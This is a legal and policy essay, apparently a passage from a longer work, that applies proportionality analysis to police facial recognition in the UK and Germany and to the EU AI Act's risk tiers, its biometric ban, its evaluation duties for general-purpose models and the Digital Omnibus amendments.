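Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried out fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the cameras led to 173 arrests, including those of suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. It adds that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

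The arrests satisfy the suitability step but are much weaker evidence of necessity. To judge necessity, a court would need to know how many of the 173 people police would have found anyway, for example by visiting known addresses or by running footage of a particular crime through the software afterwards.

The drop in crime has the same weakness, though it looks more impressive. It is measured against the same area a year earlier, so it may reflect a trend across London, extra officers around the cameras, or offenders moving to the next district. Police could test this by randomly choosing which of several similar areas get cameras first, then comparing those areas with the rest.

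The figures amount to one arrest for about every 2,700 people who passed. In balancing, a court following Bridges would give little weight to the scans that led to no arrest, while a court following the German approach would treat their number as making the interference more severe. Either court should ask how many alerts were wrong, what happened to the people stopped, and how serious the offences behind the remaining arrests were. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, for instance, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them. Whether the other 79 stops were useful supervision or fruitless intrusion depends on what officers learned from them.

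The government published these figures on 4 November 2026 together with plans for new legislation. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office says it intends to create specific statutory powers and an independent oversight body. That body could ask a court to bar a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. Use would have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", and officers could use the cameras only if they believed that wanted people could be in the area. In a large city, wanted people could be in almost any busy place, so how much this condition restricts the police will depend largely on what evidence the law requires for that belief.

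As of 17 November, the government had not yet laid before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. That day the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans but asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). On 25 November Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced an investigation into whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

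### Germany: repairs instead of bans

German critics object instead that the state can learn from the test how to obtain the power it wants. In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) counts nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the security authorities' information powers in which the Federal Constitutional Court told the legislature to repair the law rather than rejecting the tool outright. The 2023 judgment on police data analysis followed the same pattern. Hesse and Hamburg then revised their laws, and the federal and other state governments began legislating to create similar powers.

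Police in several states already use automated data analysis, and federal bills would extend it to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that these bills do nothing to stop officers from searching far more data than they need to find what they are looking for. They also leave questions about discrimination, human control and access to the courts unanswered.

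Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, considers the new powers unconstitutional even before an officer runs a search. To prepare for the analysis, police permanently merge data about suspects, victims, witnesses and uninvolved people into one pool. The laws set no time limit for storage and no threshold for what goes in.

A defender can reply that the test is meant to repair laws. It leaves the choice of tools to elected legislatures but makes them limit the damage, and a repaired law may be far narrower than the one the court rejected. That reply depends on legislatures adopting the limits. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of the court's advice on making the interference less severe.

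The number of repair orders does not settle the dispute, because we cannot tell from it what governments would have enacted without judicial review. Constitutional complaints against two of the new laws have reached the court, according to Bäuerle, and the rulings on them will be more informative. If the judges uphold laws that adopt few of the limits they recommended, the critics will have a much stronger case. If they strike the laws down, that would show that the court enforces its limits, but also that its first ruling did not deter lawmakers from testing them.

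### Do facts or political preferences decide?

If Tsakyrakis is right that talk of weights hides moral choices, judges with different politics should often reach different results on the same facts. Researchers have looked for evidence by examining which step of the test laws fail. In 2007 Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, compared that court with the Supreme Court of Canada. He found that balancing had become the most important step in Germany but played only a residual role in Canada, where the court relied mainly on the necessity step. Courts can therefore apply much the same test but rely to very different degrees on balancing, its most contested part.

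Niels Petersen and Andrej Lang have both examined the German decisions systematically. In *Balancing and Judicial Self-Empowerment* (2015), Petersen found that the court was at first reluctant to use balancing to strike down statutes, but did so more once its institutional position was secure. The doctrine had hardly changed, so the court's standing seems to have influenced how far judges were willing to go. Such counts can miss some balancing, however, since a judge who thinks a law goes too far may look for a milder alternative and call the law unnecessary because that sounds less political.

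Researchers also cannot easily tell from court records whether a ruling reflects the facts or the judge's preferences. A judge who upholds a surveillance law may have found the evidence convincing or may simply favour strong policing. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mordechai Kremnitzer and Sharon Alon therefore used an experiment in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016). An experimenter can change the facts of a case, leave the rest alone, and compare the answers of people with different political views. But participants do not have to hear opposing counsel, persuade colleagues or publish reasons, which are the constraints that defenders such as Barak rely on.

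A stronger study would show sitting judges the same facial recognition scheme but vary the evidence of its benefits. It would ask some judges to work through the four steps and others only to say whether the scheme is justified. If the steps constrain judges, those who use them should respond more to the evidence and differ less along political lines. Even that result would not answer Habermas's objection, because he opposes weighing rights against policy goals however consistently judges do it.

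## Is the EU AI Act itself proportionate?

The EU legislature tried to structure the AI Act so that its restrictions on companies would be justified. According to Recital 26, in the Act's preamble, the rules should follow a "clearly defined risk-based approach", becoming stricter as the risk rises.

### The four risk tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes four levels of risk:

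- **Unacceptable risk.** Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases.
- **High risk.** Companies may sell systems that sort job applications, mark exams or assess borrowers, but they must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.
- **Limited risk.** The main duty is transparency. A chatbot's users, for example, must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine.
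- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters, video games and most other systems carry no new duties.

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's risk tiers result from two rounds of balancing. The legislature first compared the harm a type of system might do with the purpose it serves. It then compared the reduction in risk that a rule would bring with the burden on companies and public bodies. Purpose can change how the Act treats the same software. An employer may not use emotion recognition to monitor staff, but may use it for medical or safety reasons.

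Companies make some of the decisions about which systems face the Act's high-risk duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid most of those duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission has never published a method for calculating risk, and they warn of "risk hacking". A company that collects little data about harm will observe none, and might then estimate the probability of harm at zero.

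### Police use of live facial recognition

Article 5 bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, of which live facial recognition is the main example, in publicly accessible places. It makes exceptions where the use is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or finding missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
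- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state that wants to use these exceptions must first pass a law allowing it. Police may then use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must weigh the harm of not using it against the consequences for everyone's rights. *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires that the use be limited in time, place and person, and that police complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database.

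Each use also needs permission from a court or an independent authority, whose decision is binding. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* explains that police may start without permission only if urgency makes it impossible to ask first. They must then apply within 24 hours, and if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

The legislature has written most of the proportionality test into the ban. The national law provides the legal basis, the list sets out the legitimate aims, and police must show strict necessity and balance the interests before each use. Fixed cameras that scan a shopping street for months, like those in Croydon, would be hard to reconcile with these conditions.

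The ban is narrow, however. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the factors that determine whether it applies, including whether the identification is remote, in real time and used by police. Under the Act, the Moscow police in *Glukhin* could not have used live facial recognition to find a man suspected only of failing to notify the authorities of a protest. But they first identified him from pictures posted online, and the Act treats that kind of later search as high-risk without banning it outright.

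### Would a complete ban go too far?

Campaigners wanted a ban without exceptions. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports that the European Parliament supported a full ban in June 2023 but gave it up in the compromise of that December. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting rights during the negotiations. The final list of prohibitions was longer than the one the Commission had proposed.

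Opponents of the exceptions can argue that they undo the ban, because searching for one person means scanning everyone who walks past. A city also has to install the cameras and software before an emergency, and once it owns them, police will want to use them more widely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines recognise that a "feeling of constant surveillance" may discourage people from protesting. Passers-by cannot tell whether a camera is being used to find an abducted child or is switched off, so a strict rule on when police may use it does little to remove that feeling.

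Requiring a judge's permission is a safeguard only if judges sometimes refuse. Article 5 requires annual reports on the use of these systems, including decisions on requests for authorisation. If authorities approve almost every request, or police routinely claim urgency, the campaigners will have been right about the exceptions.

The objection to a complete ban is that police could not use the cameras to find an abducted child, even if a judge was convinced that nothing else would find the child in time. It is less obvious whose rights the ban would violate, because a police force has no right to privacy or free expression. The objection therefore has to rely on the state's duty to protect victims' lives, or on Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, which applies even if no right is at stake.

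At the necessity step, defenders of exceptions would say that requiring judicial permission protects privacy about as well as a ban. Campaigners would answer that a ban protects it better because it leaves no system to misuse. If they are right, no milder measure is equally effective, and the dispute moves to balancing. A court would skip balancing if it held that scanning crowds violates the essence of the right to private life, but the Strasbourg court left that question open in *Glukhin*.

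Judges would probably let the EU legislature choose either solution, since the choice involves policy as well as law. They should be stricter with a national law that uses the exceptions. Such a law authorises the scanning and so interferes with privacy directly, and the AI Act does not exempt it from the Charter.

### The burden on companies

Companies complain that the Act's requirements are too burdensome. Article 16 of the Charter protects their freedom to conduct a business, but only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The Court of Justice has interpreted this wording to allow a broad range of public intervention. In *Sky Österreich* (2013) it upheld a rule that required the holder of exclusive football rights to let other broadcasters show short news extracts, and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access. An AI company that relied on Article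 16 alone would therefore have a difficult case.

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, makes a better argument by judging the Act against its own principle that rules should follow risk. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepts that principle but finds that important provisions don't follow it. The Act sorts systems into closed categories fixed in advance, without properly comparing risks and benefits. Its definition of AI is too broad, and companies already covered by rules for their own industry face double burdens. He concludes that the Act regulates too much in some areas and too little in others, but thinks the Commission can correct much of this through guidelines, technical standards and changes to the high-risk list. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported his research, although Ebers describes the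 work as independent.

Fixed categories include some harmless systems. A program that ranks job applicants for a small firm falls in the same category as one that screens millions of people. But assessing every system individually would cost companies and regulators more, and would give companies more chances to choose the risk estimate that suits them. Ebers's proposal would make the burden fit the risk better only if someone can measure the risk reliably.

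Defenders of the Act rely on the precautionary principle, which lets the EU act against a possible serious harm before the evidence is complete. The Commission said in its 2000 communication on the principle that a total ban is not always proportionate but is sometimes the only possible response. Gasiola and colleagues find that the Act likewise considers the severity of a harm first and its probability afterwards, if at all.

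Precaution still requires some evidence. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) studied the Commission's 2021 proposal and the public consultations that preceded it, and found little evidence for the risk tiers. In their view, the Commission disregarded what it had learned on several important points, including whether one law for all industries was better than separate rules for each. It said the duties matched the scale of risks without explaining how the evidence supported that scale.

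This criticism supports Ebers's point about the evidence but does not show that the Act is too strict. If nobody established how dangerous the listed systems are, some of the rules may be too weak. The critics also acknowledge that violations of rights are hard to quantify, so the legislature could not have produced the kind of data it would expect for a chemical.

### Choosing a tier with Alexy's formula

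In *AI Risk Assessment*, which was based on drafts of the Act, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues propose a way to judge whether a system belongs in its risk tier. They would first describe how the system might cause harm in practice, then use a simplified version of Alexy's weight formula to check whether the tier is proportionate.

One of their examples is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The danger depends on several factors that can make each other worse. For instance, biased training data does more damage if the program is opaque, and still more if judges don't understand the program's limits. Existing safeguards, such as rules on data quality, reduce the danger.

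The formula then compares two products. The first is how much the tier hinders the system's purpose, here public safety, multiplied by the abstract weight of that purpose. A ban scores 16 for hindrance, the high-risk duties 4, the limited-risk duties 2 and minimal risk 1. The second is the importance of protecting the value at risk, here the principle that courts punish people for their own guilt, multiplied by the abstract weight of that value. Both abstract weights and the importance of protection score 4.

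Novelli and colleagues divide the first product by the second and accept any result from 1 to 4. Below 1 the rules are too weak, and above 4 they are too strict. They calculate the result for a ban, and the same numbers give results for the other tiers:

| Tier | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (ban) | (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4 | Acceptable |
| High risk | (4 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 1 | Acceptable |
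| Limited risk | (2 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = ½ | Too weak |
| Minimal risk | (1 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = ¼ | Too weak |

The method rules out leaving the software almost unregulated, but it accepts both a ban and a permission with conditions, so it doesn't settle the choice that matters most to the company and the defendant. It accepts both because its upper limit is 4, whereas in Alexy's own version any result above 1 means that the measure goes too far. Novelli and colleagues set a higher limit because they borrow the rule in British safety law that a precaution is excessive only if its burden is "grossly disproportionate" to the gain. A regulator who preferred Alexy's limit would reject the ban on the same facts.

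### Testing general-purpose models, step by step

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have their own rules outside the four tiers. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate and reduce dangers such as major accidents, help with making biological weapons, and loss of control over the model. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 describes how they can comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrections, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*.

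Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the proportionality test to this duty in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They ask when a regulator may require a particular evaluation, a narrower question than whether the duty itself is valid. Several of them work for the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the duty, or for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

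Preventing mass harm is clearly a legitimate aim, but a provider could reply that its own model poses no such danger. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that Article 51, read literally, covers any model among the most advanced, even one with near-perfect safeguards. It argues for a narrower reading, under which a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. A regulator could answer that nobody knows how good a model's safeguards are until someone tests them.

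Mougan and colleagues consider an evaluation suitable only if it is realistic, scientifically rigorous, specific to the risk and sensitive enough to detect changes in ability. A regulator learns very little from a test that every model passes. Providers can point out that many existing tests don't meet these criteria. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, for example, finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. But a measure is suitable if it contributes to its aim, and the regulator can treat these defects as a reason to require better tests.

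Necessity depends on whether a less burdensome test would be equally informative. Mougan and colleagues compare three ways of testing whether a model could help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in software:

- **HonestCyberEval** directs the model to code that contains planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails even this is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success proves much less.
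- **BountyBench** resembles the work of security experts more closely and covers more kinds of task, but the evaluator has to set up several systems.
- **CyberGym** uses the largest and most varied set of flaws, so its results are statistically more reliable. It also appears to be the most expensive.

All three can be necessary, because each provides a level of information that the others cannot provide with less burden. A provider can use this step to reject a test only if a lighter one is just as good. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes that harder, because its signatories accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. In practice, the provider has to prove that the lighter test is enough.

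At the balancing step, Mougan and colleagues suggest that regulators start with cheap tests and demand harder ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. The burden should also depend on the provider's size. A provider might object that this process has no fixed end, since testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough, and that it gives outsiders access to sensitive parts of its model. The regulator would answer that precaution justifies continuing to test while a grave risk remains uncertain.

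The paper concedes that nobody yet has a good method for weighing information against burden, and that the choice requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". That phrase invites Tsakyrakis's objection. Still, the earlier steps narrow the choice considerably by removing uninformative tests and tests that are more burdensome than an equally informative alternative.

Proportionality can also guide how a regulator reads an unclear duty. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses it to interpret the rules on who within a company oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk. The report combines proportionality with *effet utile*, the principle that a rule must be read so that it achieves its purpose. A small provider might therefore need a simpler structure than a large one, but it would still have to make someone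 responsible for each risk. The same approach could limit evaluation duties without a court having to strike them down.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments, now in force, postpone the high-risk duties. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

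The Omnibus also added a ninth prohibition to Article 5. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* says the Omnibus also simplified obligations for smaller organisations. Another amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the reason given was that such codes "have limited legal effect".

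None of these changes relaxes the "strictly necessary" condition for live facial recognition by police. The delay gives companies longer to prepare for the high-risk duties but does not make those duties lighter once they apply. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). The delay also means that people whom a high-risk system might harm wait longer for protection.

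### Would the Act survive in court?

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the Act's validity yet. The period for challenging it directly ended in 2024, but a national court that doubts its validity can still refer the question to the Court. A company could also contest a Commission decision against it, such as a fine, and argue in the same case that the underlying rule is invalid. The new enforcement powers make such a case more likely.

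The company would have to show that the rule was "manifestly inappropriate", and precedent favours the legislature. The United Kingdom challenged the EU directive on working time, complaining that nobody had explained why less restrictive measures would not protect workers as well. Grozdanovski and De Cooman report that the Court still upheld the main rules, because they contributed directly to health and safety and the legislature had wide discretion over social policy. The Court applied a similarly lenient standard when British farmers challenged a worldwide ban on their beef exports.

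Although the legislature has wide discretion, it must gather evidence, base its choice on objective criteria, and consider whether its aims justify even substantial losses for some businesses. In *Monsanto* (2011), a case about genetically modified maize, the Court also required a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed before a state could take emergency measures. Grozdanovski and De Cooman doubt that the evidence behind the AI Act would meet that standard. They still think the Court might uphold the Act because it is consistent with the EU's values and existing laws. The Court would then be demanding less proof for risks to rights than for risks to health.

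That outcome is plausible, since no laboratory can measure the harm of an unfair hiring decision the way it can measure the harm of a toxin. But the legislature could document how often such systems make unfair decisions, what the duties cost, and why rules for individual industries would not have worked as well. The claim about industry rules would be the hardest to defend if the Commission did ignore the responses to its consultation.
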